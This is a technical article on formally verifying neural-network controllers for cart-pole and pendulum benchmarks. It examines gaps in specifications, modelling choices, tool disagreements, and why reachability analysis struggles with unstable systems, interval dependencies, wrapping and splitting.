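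The network in the linear problem is built from weighted sums and ReLU units, so it is Lipschitz continuous. The argument therefore applies if the network acts continuously in time and "stay there" means coming to rest. Relaxing either condition allows an exception, but neither exception helps in practice. If the cart may keep rolling, the pole can stand exactly vertical only while u equals 5.61ẋ at every instant. Even then, a full four-dimensional box of starting states can't all end up there, because the flow of a Lipschitz continuous system cannot flatten a solid region into a set with no thickness. With sample-and-hold control, a linear rule with exactly the right weights can bring a linear plant to rest in as many readings as it has state variables, but a trained network would match those weights only by coincidence.

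Edwards and colleagues' definitions reflect the same limit. They let the settling time T be infinite for convergence to the equilibrium itself, but their reach properties require a finite T and a target that is a region instead of a point.

The size of the target region affects how quickly the controller must bring the system to it. If the pole's lean shrinks as e^(−λt), it takes ln(θ₀/ε)/λ seconds to go from θ₀ to a tolerance ε. The competition's cart-pole starts as far as 0.1 from the target in position and angle and must be within 0.001 after 8 seconds, a reduction by a factor of 100. Ignoring any overshoot, this requires λ of at least 0.58 per second. At that rate, each further tenfold cut in the tolerance would add about four seconds.

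The tolerance must also allow for imperfect training. In the competition's model, the cart and pole can be at rest only when the pole is vertical and the network's output is zero. Ordinary training does not force the output to be zero exactly at the centre of the rail. If it is zero two millimetres to one side, the closed loop may converge there from every start and hold the pole still. The controller would still violate the specification, which requires x to be within one millimetre of the centre.

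### Two forces and no resting point

The nonlinear cart-pole from 2019 has a more basic problem, which is that the upright state isn't an equilibrium under its controller. The controller has to push with 10 newtons in one direction or the other, and the upright state is an equilibrium only when the force is zero.

The equations of motion show how far from rest the pole must be. With θ = 0 and θ̇ = 0, the terms for gravity and rotation vanish. A push of 10 newtons on a total mass of 1.1 kg then gives an angular acceleration of size

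|θ̈| = (10/1.1) / [0.5 × (4/3 − 0.1/1.1)] = 9.09/0.621 ≈ 14.6 rad/s²

Each push tips the pole in the opposite direction at this rate. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not state how often the controller chooses a push. Over Gym's usual step of 0.02 seconds, the angular velocity changes by 14.6 × 0.02, or about 0.29 radians per second.

Near upright, each step changes the angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second, so |θ̇| must be at least about 0.146 at the start or end of every step. The best possible controller alternates its pushes so that the angular velocity swings between −0.146 and +0.146. Training cannot lower this limit, because it follows from the plant and the available forces.

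The angle stays much closer to zero than the angular velocity does. In the alternating pattern, the pole leaves vertical at 0.146 radians per second, stops after a hundredth of a second and comes back, so it never leans more than about 0.0007 radians. A controller could in principle keep θ within ±0.001, but it would have to time its pushes almost perfectly. The same tolerance for θ̇ would be about 146 times too small. To meet it with pushes of this size, the controller would have to choose a push more than 7,000 times a second.

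The cart also shakes. Each push accelerates it at about 9.8 metres per second squared, which changes its velocity by almost 0.2 metres per second in a step. Its speed is therefore at least 0.098 metres per second at either the start or the end of the step.

The pole cannot rest at any other angle within the limits. A constant push can hold it at a steady lean by accelerating the cart towards the lean, but with 10 newtons that lean is about 43°, far beyond the permitted 15°. Taken literally, "θ = 0 and stay there" is therefore false for every network with this pair of forces and any fixed time step, whatever the starting state. A usable specification needs either a tolerance above these minimum values or a controller that can choose smaller forces. The competition's cart-pole has such a controller. The network's output is multiplied by 2 metres per second squared to give the cart's acceleration,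 which can shrink to zero as the pole settles.

### Gaps in the competition's formulas

The competition's formula for the cart-pole is

G[8,10](x, θ and θ̇ within ±0.001)

The formula sets no conditions before 8 seconds. In the text, Sasaki and colleagues place the cart's position between −0.5 and 0.5, but the formula omits this range. For example, a run satisfies the formula if the cart reaches 0.9 metres in the third second, then returns and is stationary at the centre by the eighth. On a real rail that ends half a metre from the centre, the cart would have hit the stop. The formula doesn't limit the pole's angle before 8 seconds either, so the pole could swing below the horizontal and come back up.

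The formula is stricter than necessary in one respect. The angle θ can take any real value, and in the model every multiple of 2π describes the same upright position. A pole that turns a full circle before settling upright at θ = 2π does not satisfy the formula, because 2π is not within 0.001 of zero.

The formula also omits cart velocity, but within the window its other conditions keep the velocity below one centimetre per second, given the competition's constants. The cart must stay in a band two millimetres wide for two seconds, and it can hardly accelerate because any noticeable push would tip the pole out of tolerance. Before the window, the formula puts no limit on the velocity.

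A version that matches the text more closely would be

G[0,10](|x| ≤ 0.5 and |θ| ≤ θ̄) and G[8,10](x, ẋ, θ and θ̇ within tolerance)

The benchmark gives no value for θ̄, so someone would have to choose one. The added bounds need little extra computation in a tool that propagates sets, because the tool already computes the reachable set for the first 8 seconds to get to the window and only has to compare it with the limits.

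The single-pendulum formula, G[0.5,1](0 ≤ θ ≤ 1), is a different kind of property. The rod starts with a lean of between 57° and 67°, possibly still falling, and the lean must stay between 0 and 57° from 0.5 to 1 second. To meet this from the worst starting state, the rod needs a constant angular acceleration of at least 2.2 radians per second squared towards the vertical, while gravity pulls the other way.

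The formula does not require the rod to converge to upright. With the competition's constants, a steady torque of about −0.2 balances gravity at a lean of 0.9 radians, or 52°. A controller that brought the rod to that lean in time and held it there would satisfy the formula without coming near the vertical. A controller that sends the rod through upright at high speed just after the first second would also satisfy it. But a controller that reaches upright in 0.8 seconds and overshoots by a hundredth of a radian before settling violates the formula, because θ becomes negative within the window. A "verified" result for the single pendulum therefore shows that the angle stays within bounds for half a second, which neither implies stabilisation nor follows from it.

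Chang and colleagues' specification for CartPole-v1 covers even less. The cart's position and the pole's angle start between −0.1 and 0, with both velocities zero, and the pole must be within π/15 radians (12°) of vertical at the final step. The specification sets no condition on the steps in between, so the pole may lean past 12° and return. In one set of their tests, the horizon is 25 steps, or half a second. In that time, a pole starting with a lean of 0.05 radians would stay close enough to vertical to end within 12° even with no push.

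Their paper also shows how a formula can misstate the intended requirement. The text describes the goal as a pole balanced within the tolerance, but the printed goal set contains the states in which |θ| ≥ π/15. As printed, a pole leaning at least 12° meets the goal, so a controller that drops the pole could pass. This is probably only a typographical error, but a sound tool would not catch it, because the tool checks the formula it is given.

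## Which modelling choices change what the specification means?

A formula such as "|x| ≤ 0.5 at all times" refers to a variable in the plant's equations, so a verdict on it holds only for those equations and the way the controller is connected to them. Researchers use the name "cart-pole" for several different plants. The controller may set a force, an acceleration or a motor voltage, the track may or may not have friction, and time may be continuous or advance in steps. In the competition's single-pendulum problem, changing one such choice reverses the verdict even when the network, starting states and formula stay the same.

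### Force, acceleration or voltage

In Gym's cart-pole and in *safe-control-gym* (2021), a benchmark suite for learned controllers, the input is a force on the cart, and the pole also exerts a force on the cart. With Gym's constants, if the pole starts at rest with a lean of 0.1 radians and no input force acts, the falling pole accelerates the cart in the opposite direction at about seven centimetres per second squared.

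The competition's cart-pole has no such reaction. In the equations that Sasaki and colleagues give, the network's output f sets the cart's acceleration directly:

ẍ = 2f

θ̈ = [ml(g sin θ − 2f cos θ) − μθ̇]/I

where m, l and I are the pole's mass, length and moment of inertia, and μ is the friction at the hinge. When f is zero, the cart keeps its velocity whatever the pole does. The cart's mass does not appear, and neither does friction on the track. This is a fair model of a cart whose motor drive measures its own motion and adjusts the force until the acceleration matches the command. If the motor only supplies a force, the proof doesn't cover the cart until someone shows that the force produces the commanded acceleration.

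*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) models a laboratory cart-pole whose input is the voltage on a DC motor. At a fixed voltage, the motor exerts less force on the cart as the cart speeds up, so the plant's equations have to include the motor.

The range of forces the controller can apply also matters. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, keep Gym's masses and lengths but let the force vary continuously. The force can then shrink to zero, so the closed loop has a resting point, which it cannot have when the controller must choose between two fixed pushes. The maximum force determines which starts are recoverable. A pole at rest at an angle θ from upright can return directly to upright only if tan θ is less than the maximum force divided by the total weight.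 Gym's maximum of 10 newtons gives a limit of about 43°. *Bilinear Mamba-Koopman Neural MPC for Varying Dynamics* (2026) allows 20 newtons and rounds g up to 10, which raises the limit to about 61°. The specification "start at rest with a lean of 50° and stay within 60°" is therefore impossible on the first plant and achievable on the second, although both would be called cart-poles.

The constants can also contradict each other. The competition gives two values for the pole's moment of inertia, 0.0105 and 0.0101 kg m². With the smaller value, both gravity and the cart's acceleration turn the pole about 4% more strongly. Neither value fits the pole described. The equation places the pole's centre of mass at a distance l from the hinge, so its inertia about the hinge must be at least ml², which is 0.0134 kg m² here. Friction aside, the equations describe a uniform pole about 46 or 48 centimetres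 long, depending on the inertia used, while the listed length is 41 centimetres. A proof about these equations is still valid, but it applies to the longer pole rather than the one listed.

### Florian's correction and when it matters

Barto, Sutton and Anderson's 1983 equations included friction between the cart and the track as a constant force μ_c opposing the cart's motion. Other researchers copied these equations, for example in *Truncating Temporal Differences* and *A Hierarchical Approach to Designing Approximate Reasoning-Based Controllers for Dynamic Physical Systems* (2013).

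The constant was the mistake that Florian (2007), in *Correct Equations for the Dynamics of the Cart-Pole System*, put right. Sliding friction is proportional to the force that presses the cart onto the track, and a moving pole changes that force. *Neural Solvers for Fast and Accurate Numerical Optimal Control* (2022) gives the corrected version as

N = (M + m)g − ml(θ̈ sin θ + θ̇² cos θ)

where M is the cart's mass and l is now half the pole's length. The friction force is μ_c N, with μ_c now a coefficient instead of a force.

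With Gym's masses, N is 10.8 newtons when the pole stands still. A pole passing through upright at one radian per second reduces N by 0.05 newtons, or about 0.5%. At five radians per second, which a pole might reach when a controller swings it up from below, the reduction is 1.25 newtons, or 12%. The correction is therefore minor for balancing and larger for swing-up. *Neural Solvers for Fast and Accurate Numerical Optimal Control* points out that the corrected equations reduce to Gym's when there is no friction, so the correction makes no difference in that case.

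Le and colleagues use what they call Florian's corrected frictionless dynamics, which are the same as the ordinary ones. However, their printed equation for the cart divides by the total mass twice, which gives an upright cart-pole an acceleration of 8.9 m/s² under a 10-newton push instead of the correct 9.8 m/s². If the error is only in the printed formula, it doesn't affect their results, but anyone who copies the formula will verify a system with different dynamics.

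Green's *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task* corrects one error in the 1983 paper but introduces another. The 1983 paper lists g as −9.8, although its equations need a positive value. With a negative value, gravity pulls the pole towards upright and the balancing problem disappears. Green could not establish whether the original experiments used the negative value. Green also wrongly replaces the standard factor 4/3 in the equation for θ̈ with 7/3. The 4/3 is the sum of 1, for carrying the pole's centre around the hinge, and 1/3, for turning the pole about its own centre. Green's derivation already contains the 1 and then adds the full 4/3, so it counts the 1 twice. An uncontrolled pole takes about 0.71 seconds to fall from 0.05 radians to 12° under Green's equations, but 0.53 seconds under the standard ones, so a controller verified on Green's equations might fail to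 balance the pole under the standard ones.

Whether friction is present usually matters more than its exact form. With the friction coefficient of 0.1 in *Neural Solvers for Fast and Accurate Numerical Optimal Control*, a stationary cart does not move until the horizontal force on it exceeds about 1.1 newtons. If a controller's commands shrink near the target, the cart can stick while the pole starts to tip, and the system may end up rocking slightly instead of coming to rest. A proof of stabilisation for a frictionless model does not rule out this behaviour.

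The sudden change in friction when the cart reverses is hard for numerical methods to handle, so Green recommends a friction force proportional to velocity, and *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) smooths the change over a small range of speeds. Either choice removes the sticking, and therefore the behaviour that could violate the specification.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) compares two estimates of a cart-pole's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to upright. Both estimates were for a frictionless track. When friction rose to 9.1 newtons for each metre per second of cart speed, the estimate from an earlier method no longer held, but the paper's own estimate still held. That is very heavy friction for a one-kilogram cart, so the test does not show how much friction the earlier estimate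 could have tolerated.

### Continuous time, Euler steps and the gaps between readings

The equations of motion give rates of change at every instant, while a simulator advances in steps. The simplest method, forward Euler, assumes that the rates stay constant during each step:

x(k + 1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt

Here x is the whole state and f gives its rates of change. Sasaki and colleagues use this rule to define discrete-time versions of the competition's plants. Barto, Sutton and Anderson also used it, with 0.02-second steps, after a comparison with a more accurate method showed no differences they thought significant.

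The errors build up over longer runs. Green simulated a pole that falls from horizontal and swings freely for 15 seconds. With Euler steps of 0.005 or 0.01 seconds, the pole rose higher on each swing, although friction should have made the swings smaller. To keep the final angle accurate to 0.01 radians, Euler's method needed 10,000 steps a second. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which combines several estimates of the rates of change within each step, needed only six.

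Even if the cart's motion is computed exactly, checking the position only when the controller reads the state can miss violations between readings. Suppose the cart must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre, and the controller sets its acceleration every 0.1 seconds and holds it constant in between. At one reading the cart is 0.499 metres from the centre and moving outwards at 0.1 metres per second, and the controller commands an inward acceleration of 2 m/s². The cart reaches 0.5015 metres after 0.05 seconds, which violates the limit, but it is back at 0.499 metres by the next reading, so both checks pass.

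| | At the reading | 0.05 s later | At the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact motion | 0.499 m | 0.5015 m | 0.499 m |
| One Euler step | 0.499 m | not computed | 0.509 m |

The cart crosses the limit by 1.5 millimetres and is back inside before the next reading. This stretch of motion therefore satisfies "within 0.5 metres at every reading" but not "within 0.5 metres at all times". The Euler model puts the cart nine millimetres outside the limit at a moment when it is really inside. Euler's method can also miss a real violation. If the cart starts at rest at 0.495 metres and accelerates outwards at 2 m/s², it is really at 0.505 metres after 0.1 seconds, but the Euler model still has it at 0.495.

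For a plant like this one, tightening the position limit by a safety margin accounts for motion between readings. If the acceleration is constant during each interval of length h and never exceeds A, a cart that is within the limit at both ends can stray past it by at most Ah²/8 in between. That is 2.5 millimetres in the example, and 0.1 millimetres with the competition's interval of 0.02 seconds and a command of 2 m/s². Proving the tighter limit at every reading then proves the original limit at all times. This works only if the positions at the readings are exact or soundly bounded, and Euler steps do not guarantee either.

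Le and colleagues treat their cart-pole as a discrete-time system because its controller acts ten times a second, and they compute reachable sets at those moments. The plant still follows the continuous equations, so its model has no Euler error. The controller does use Euler steps of 0.2 seconds to plan ahead, but errors in these predictions do not invalidate the proof. They affect only which force the controller chooses, and the analysis uses that force.

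Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied what happens when a controller trained with one stepping rule runs under another. They used Gym's pendulum and a cart-pole that starts with its pole hanging down. The pendulum uses a semi-implicit Euler rule, which updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the angle. The cart-pole used forward Euler. Controllers with high average scores still had starting states from which the system behaved badly for a long time, and sometimes forever in a repeating cycle. Short formulas fitted to trained networks had more such cases than the networks themselves.

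Cyranka and colleagues proved that these trajectories exist, using arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, which rules out rounding as the cause. Their equations for a repeating cycle require each state to follow from the previous one by the chosen stepping rule. The proofs therefore apply to the simulator's pendulum, and a continuous pendulum with the same controller might not have the same cycles.

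### One pendulum controller, two verdicts

In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum's lean must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this over the whole initial set for a controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds the torque constant between readings.

The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback. Its developers simulated the pendulum from the upper corner of the initial set, where the rod leans furthest and is falling fastest, and found that its angle was still above 1 radian at 0.5 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues record the property as falsified for immrax and verified for the other three. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had reported the disagreement a year earlier and traced it to the different treatment of the controller.

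The verdicts can differ without any tool being wrong, because they concern two different closed loops. The controller with older information succeeds, probably because it pushes slightly harder as the rod returns to the vertical. A controller of this kind is likely to reduce its push as the rod picks up speed, but with sample-and-hold the torque still reflects the velocity at the last reading, when the rod was moving back more slowly. The extra push would bring the rod back slightly sooner, and the deadline at 0.5 seconds leaves little room. Neither competition report tests this explanation.

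The disagreement also matters in practice, because the three proofs hold for 20 readings a second, and an engineer who installs a much faster computer to take readings more often could lose the property without changing the network. As the interval between readings shrinks, the sample-and-hold trajectory from the upper corner approaches the continuous one. If the continuous trajectory is still clearly outside the limit at 0.5 seconds, the sample-and-hold trajectory must also be outside it once the readings are frequent enough.

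### What a complete specification should state

Besides the initial set, the formula, the network's weights, the plant's constants and a rule for ties, a specification needs to settle these points:

- **Input.** Whether the network's output is a force, an acceleration or a voltage, with its scale and limits.
- **Plant.** The friction law, and whether the pole's length is measured to its end or to its centre.
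- **Time.** Whether the plant moves continuously or by a stepping rule, and if the latter, which rule and step size.
- **Controller timing.** How often the controller reads the state, whether it holds its output, and how long a command takes to arrive.
- **Scope of the formula.** Whether it applies at every instant or only at the readings.

The competition's cart-pole shows why the delay needs its own entry. Sasaki and colleagues give its controller "a latency" of 0.02 seconds, which in ordinary engineering usage would mean that each command takes effect 0.02 seconds after the reading. But elsewhere they describe the problem as having frequent control steps, which suggests that 0.02 seconds is the interval between readings. An uncontrolled pole in this plant can move about 12% further from vertical in that time, so the two interpretations define different closed loops.

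The competition's organisers currently share the plants as plain code, such as MATLAB functions, the networks in several file formats, and the specifications in a plain text file. This arrangement still leaves ambiguities. For a benchmark on controlling the orientation of a rigid body, the 2026 text first requires the system to avoid an unsafe set, but then gives the aim as showing that the specification does not hold. The results table lists immrax's result on this benchmark as falsified, while the accompanying text describes it as verified.

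Sasaki and colleagues propose a standard machine-readable format for the initial set and the kind of property, modelled on VNNLIB, an existing file format for properties of networks on their own. They also suggest a single file that records the control period, the specification and how the controller connects to the plant, so that tools could run each benchmark automatically. If that file included the feedback rule, a tool that supports only continuous feedback could report the single pendulum as unsupported instead of returning a verdict on a different problem.

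## What makes these properties hard to verify?

In 2026, three tools each verified the single pendulum in less than five seconds, but no tool proved the cart-pole property for the full initial set. The two benchmarks differ in several ways that matter for a proof:

| | Single pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Controller readings within the horizon | 20 | 500 |
| Growth rate of a small lean without control | 1.4 per second | 5.4 per second |
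| Growth over the whole horizon at that rate | about 4 times | more than 10²³ times |
| Width of the angle's range at the start | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Width of the angle's range in the target | 1 | 0.002 |

The other benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe each need at most 50 readings. The instability, the small target and any limit on the cart's acceleration are part of the cart-pole problem itself, so every method has to deal with them. Current methods add another difficulty because they lose information about how the variables depend on one another.

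### How fast errors grow

Near the upright position, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1. With the competition's constants, the equation for the pole becomes

θ̈ = 30.6θ − 0.2θ̇ − 6.2f

where f is the network's output. If f is zero, a lean that grows as e^(λt) must satisfy λ² + 0.2λ − 30.6 = 0. The positive solution is λ ≈ 5.43 per second. A small lean therefore doubles every 0.13 seconds and grows by a factor of about 1.115 between one reading and the next. Over 500 intervals the factor is about e⁵⁴, which is more than 10²³.

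Under a working controller, a real pole doesn't fall at the uncontrolled rate, because the controller responds to the lean. But a verification tool may bound the network's outputs without tracking how they depend on the lean. It then can't use the controller's response to shrink the set of possible states, so any uncertainty about the lean grows at the uncontrolled rate. To bound the angle to within 0.001 radians after 8 seconds, the tool would need a starting range with a half-width of about 10⁻²² radians, far smaller than the gap of about 10⁻¹⁷ between adjacent double-precision numbers near 0.1.

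### What a limited acceleration can recover

The cart's largest acceleration limits how far a pole at rest can lean and still be recovered. For a moving pole, the limit also depends on the angular velocity. Leaving out friction at the hinge, the linearised equation is

θ̈ = λ²(θ − a/g)

where a is the cart's acceleration and λ² = mlg/I. Now combine the angle and the angular velocity into one number, z = θ + θ̇/λ. If z is zero, the pole is moving towards upright at just the right speed to come to rest there without help. The rate of change of z is

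ż = θ̇ + θ̈/λ = λ(z − a/g)

If z is greater than a_max/g, where a_max is the largest available acceleration, then ż is positive whatever the controller does, and z keeps growing. Likewise, if z is less than −a_max/g, it keeps decreasing, so the pole is recoverable only if |z| < a_max/g. Hinge friction slightly changes the number that divides θ̇, but not the limit.

Sasaki and colleagues multiply the network's output by 2 m/s², which they call the cart's "acceleration magnitude", but they give no range for the output. If it stays between −1 and 1, as that name suggests, the limit on |z| is 2/9.8, or about 0.204. A controller could then recover a pole at rest leaning by up to about 11.5°, or an upright pole rotating at up to about 1.1 radians per second. Beyond the limit, it would have to let the pole fall and swing it up again.

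The benchmark's worst starting states have |z| = 0.1 + 0.05/5.5, or about 0.109, which is a little over half the limit of 0.204. That margin is more than a good controller needs, but a tool's over-approximation can use it up quickly. At the uncontrolled rate, z grows from 0.109 to the limit in about 0.12 seconds, or six readings.

Once the computed set crosses the limit, it contains states from which the pole falls under any controller, and every later set must include those falls. Even if every real trajectory stays well inside the limit, the tool can't complete a proof without going back and computing a tighter set.

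### Losing the link between state and control

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to calculate with sets, replaces each quantity with a range and combines the ranges. The result can be too wide because the method treats repeated occurrences of a variable as unrelated, which is called the dependency problem. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1.

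In a closed loop, the state and the control are related in the same way. Suppose the controller sets the cart's acceleration to 17z m/s², which stays below 2 m/s² for every start in the benchmark. Between two readings, instability turns z into 1.115z and the cart's acceleration subtracts 0.2z. The result is

z⁺ = 1.115z − 0.2z = 0.915z

where z⁺ is the value at the next reading. Every trajectory converges, and z shrinks by 8.5% per reading.

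Interval arithmetic gives a different answer because it treats z and the correction 0.2z as independent. If z lies between −r and r, the correction lies between −0.2r and 0.2r. The calculation then allows the largest z to occur with the correction meant for the smallest, which pushes z further out. The new half-width is 1.115r + 0.2r = 1.315r.

| Readings | True half-width of z | Half-width from interval arithmetic |
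|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 1.69 |

The computed range passes the recoverability limit at the third reading, 0.06 seconds into the run. It also grows faster than it would for an uncontrolled pole, because the analysis treats the controller's correction as an extra disturbance.

This failure comes from the method. A tool that keeps the formula z⁺ = 0.915z can substitute it into itself to get z after k readings as 0.915ᵏ times the starting value. It can easily do this for 500 readings because the closed loop is stable, even though the plant is unstable.

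A neural network makes it harder to track how the control output depends on the state, because no single linear formula describes the output over the whole set of states. A verification tool can approximate the output with a linear formula plus an error range, but it then treats the error as independent of the state. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit lies between −w and w, any straight line that stays on or above the unit's output must be at least w/2 above it when the input is zero. The tool has to carry such errors through the later layers and then through the plant.

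Manzanas Lopez and colleagues warned in 2019 that simply joining a tool for differential equations to a tool for networks leads to severe overestimation. Such a combination passes only a range of outputs from the network to the plant, much as in the example above.

More careful methods lose dependencies gradually. Le and colleagues use Taylor models, which describe each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder, an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Only the polynomial keeps the dependencies. Multiplying two Taylor models also multiplies each remainder by the range of the other model's polynomial, so the remainders compound. Once they are large, the calculation becomes interval arithmetic and the error builds up quickly.

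Computed bounds can diverge even when the initial set is tiny. Le and colleagues tested a cart-pole whose starting positions covered only a tenth of a millimetre, with every other variable fixed. Without their techniques for controlling the remainders, the bounds diverged after the cart and pole reversed direction. However, their controller is harder to analyse than a small network because it runs eight optimisation steps at every reading, and the formula for one of the gradients has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator. The experiment therefore does not show how quickly bounds would diverge for a network.

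### Wrapping

Tools can also lose the dependence between state variables. For example, suppose the state of a closed loop with two state variables turns by 45° around the equilibrium and moves 10% closer to it at each step, so every trajectory converges.

Suppose the initial set is the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. After one step, the true set is a smaller square standing on one corner, which reaches 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27 from the origin along each axis. A tool that stores only a range for each variable has to enclose this set in an upright square of half-width 1.27. The next step turns that larger square, and the tool has to enclose the result again. After ten steps, the true set is an upright square of half-width 0.35, but the computed one has a half-width of about 11.

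Verification is hard partly because the wrapping effect loosens the bounds on reachable states. When the set of states rotates, each new box drawn around it adds corners that no trajectory reaches, and the next step of the analysis includes those corners as if they were reachable. A controller that overshoots and comes back causes this kind of rotation.

Frequent re-boxing can make wrapping worse. Suppose the state turns through a full circle without moving closer to the equilibrium. If a tool draws a new box every 45°, the box grows 16-fold over the circle. If it draws one every degree, each redrawing adds less, but there are 360 of them and the box grows about 480-fold.

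Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart-pole's frequent control steps make the computed sets more conservative, which may be part of the reason why 500 readings are so difficult to verify. Manzanas Lopez (2024), in the competition report that introduced the benchmark, also points to the frequent control steps. Neither report tests this by changing the interval between steps. The results of such a test would be hard to interpret, because a longer interval may also make the closed loop less stable.

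Wrapping is caused by the verification method, since a tool that stored the tilted square exactly would have no excess in this example. Tilted and curved shapes reduce the excess, but their descriptions tend to grow with every step, and simplifying them brings some of it back.

### Reaching a small target

The target ranges for position and angle are a hundredth as wide as the starting ranges, and the verification tool's own error must also fit inside them.

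Suppose every distance from the equilibrium shrinks at the slowest rate that meets the deadline, about 1.14% per reading, and the tool adds an error e at each reading. The total error levels off at about e/0.0114, or 87e, because old errors shrink as new ones arrive. To keep the total below 0.001, the tool must add less than about 0.000011 per reading. Even that is too much, because the true set at this rate already fills the target at 8 seconds. A closed loop that converges at 2 per second tolerates more error, because the total levels off at about 26e and the true set is far smaller than the target by the deadline.

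This calculation assumes that the tool keeps the link between state and control. If it loses the link, errors grow from one reading to the next and never level off.

The end of the run may be easier to verify than the start. The error in bounding a smooth unit such as tanh falls with the square of the set's width, while a ReLU unit that can be either on or off within the set gives an error proportional to the width. If the set shrinks enough for every ReLU unit to be clearly on or clearly off, the network is exactly linear there and this error disappears. But the tool first has to get the set that small during the early part of the run, when the set is widest.

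The target tolerance of 0.001 is part of the difficulty, although whoever writes the specification could relax it to 0.01, which would allow ten times as much error. Proofs based on Lyapunov functions are also difficult close to the equilibrium, and often leave a small region around it unchecked.

### The cost of splitting

Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes can tighten the bounds, but dividing each of the cart-pole's four state variables into k pieces produces k⁴ boxes, which is 625 for k = 5 and 160,000 for k = 20.

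Splitting works well when the excess comes from approximating curved functions, because those errors fall quickly as the boxes shrink. It does little against exponential growth. If a tool no longer tracks how the control depends on the state, halving the width of every box gives it 16 times as many boxes to analyse, but the computed set reaches a given size only 0.13 seconds later, the time in which a lean doubles.

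The number of boxes depends heavily on the method. For the single pendulum in 2024, the tool NNV divided the initial set into 35 × 40 = 1,400 boxes and took 471 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 boxes and took 14 seconds. If NNV needed 35 pieces for each of the cart-pole's four variables, it would have to analyse 1.5 million boxes, each with 25 times as many readings. At the same speed per reading, this would take nearly five months. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows how a method that is practical for two variables can become impractical for four.

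Verification can succeed with four state variables. In the TORA benchmark, a rotating weight steadies a cart attached to a spring. JuliaReach split the benchmark's four-dimensional initial set into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 boxes and verified the property in 66 seconds, but the controller takes only 20 readings in that run.

How engineers train a controller also affects how much splitting is needed to verify it. Sasaki and colleagues include two controllers with the same network layout for a robot that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes to verify the first and 25 to verify the second. A different training method can therefore reduce splitting without any change to the plant, the specification or the tool.

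### Controllers with only two pushes

In Gym's cart-pole and the nonlinear problem from 2019, the controller chooses between a left push and a right push, and the force jumps at the boundary between them. This jump makes verification harder, and the competition's cart-pole does not have it.

If the computed set straddles this boundary, the tool has to follow both pushes. They change the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second in opposite directions over Gym's usual step, so two almost identical states on either side of the boundary differ by about 0.58 radians per second after the step. The 2019 problem starts with a range of angular velocities only 0.1 radians per second wide, so following both pushes for one step can make the range nearly seven times as wide.

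If the tool keeps the two resulting sets separate, the number of sets can double at every undecided reading, and 20 such readings could produce about a million. If it merges them into one box, the box also covers the gap between them, which may contain no states the system can actually reach, and is more likely to straddle the boundary at the next reading.

A controller with only two pushes balances the pole by alternating between them, so verification cannot rely on trajectories staying away from the boundary where the push changes. Trajectories cross it repeatedly, and those from different starting states cross at different readings.

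Some of this difficulty is inherent in the problem, because real trajectories separate at the boundary where the controller switches commands, so even an exact reachable set can break into pieces. The number of pieces a tool must track depends on the method and on how tightly it bounds the set. In an aircraft benchmark with nine possible commands, CROWN-Reach avoided branching by proving at each step that only one command was possible. This works only while the set does not reach a boundary.

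Some controllers switch between whole networks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that this switching adds dependencies between consecutive control steps, so a tool also has to track which network was active for which states.

### What complexity theory says about networks

For a ReLU network on its own, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given set produces an output in a given set of outputs, when both sets are described by linear inequalities. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit Katz and colleagues with showing this, and Sälzer and Lange with later repairing parts of the proof.

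NP-complete means that a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that the question is at least as hard as every other question with this feature. Here, the short proof can be a list of which units are on and which are off. Once those are fixed, the network is linear and finding a suitable input is easy. The question is hard because the number of possible lists doubles with every unit. No known algorithm answers it for all networks in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

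This is a statement about the worst case as networks grow, and it does not make any particular small network hard to analyse. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, tested a cart-pole network with three hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. They described each unit exactly with one extra variable δ, which can only be 0 or 1. If s is the total entering the unit, y its output and M a large constant, the constraints are

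y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ s + Mδ, y ≤ M(1 − δ)

The constraints force y to equal s when δ = 0 and to be zero when δ = 1. A standard optimisation program can then search all the combinations of δ values without listing them one by one.

The network's two outputs estimate the value of pushing left and of pushing right. Lomuscio and Maganti took a box of states in which the pole leans 4° to 5° to the right, near the centre of the track and moving slowly. They checked whether the estimated value of pushing right was always at least 100 higher than that of pushing left. The program found no exceptions, so the network always pushes towards the lean in that box.

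That result covers only one decision, so it does not show that the pole stays up. An exact description of 500 decisions would need 48 × 500 = 24,000 of these two-valued variables, plus constraints for the plant's sines and cosines between readings. For networks of this size, the repeated interaction with the plant is more likely to be the obstacle than the network alone.

Some special cases are easier to verify. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) gives polynomial-time methods for linear plants with this type of controller. It also lists related problems that are NP-hard for general networks, including finding a network's Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply its output can change.

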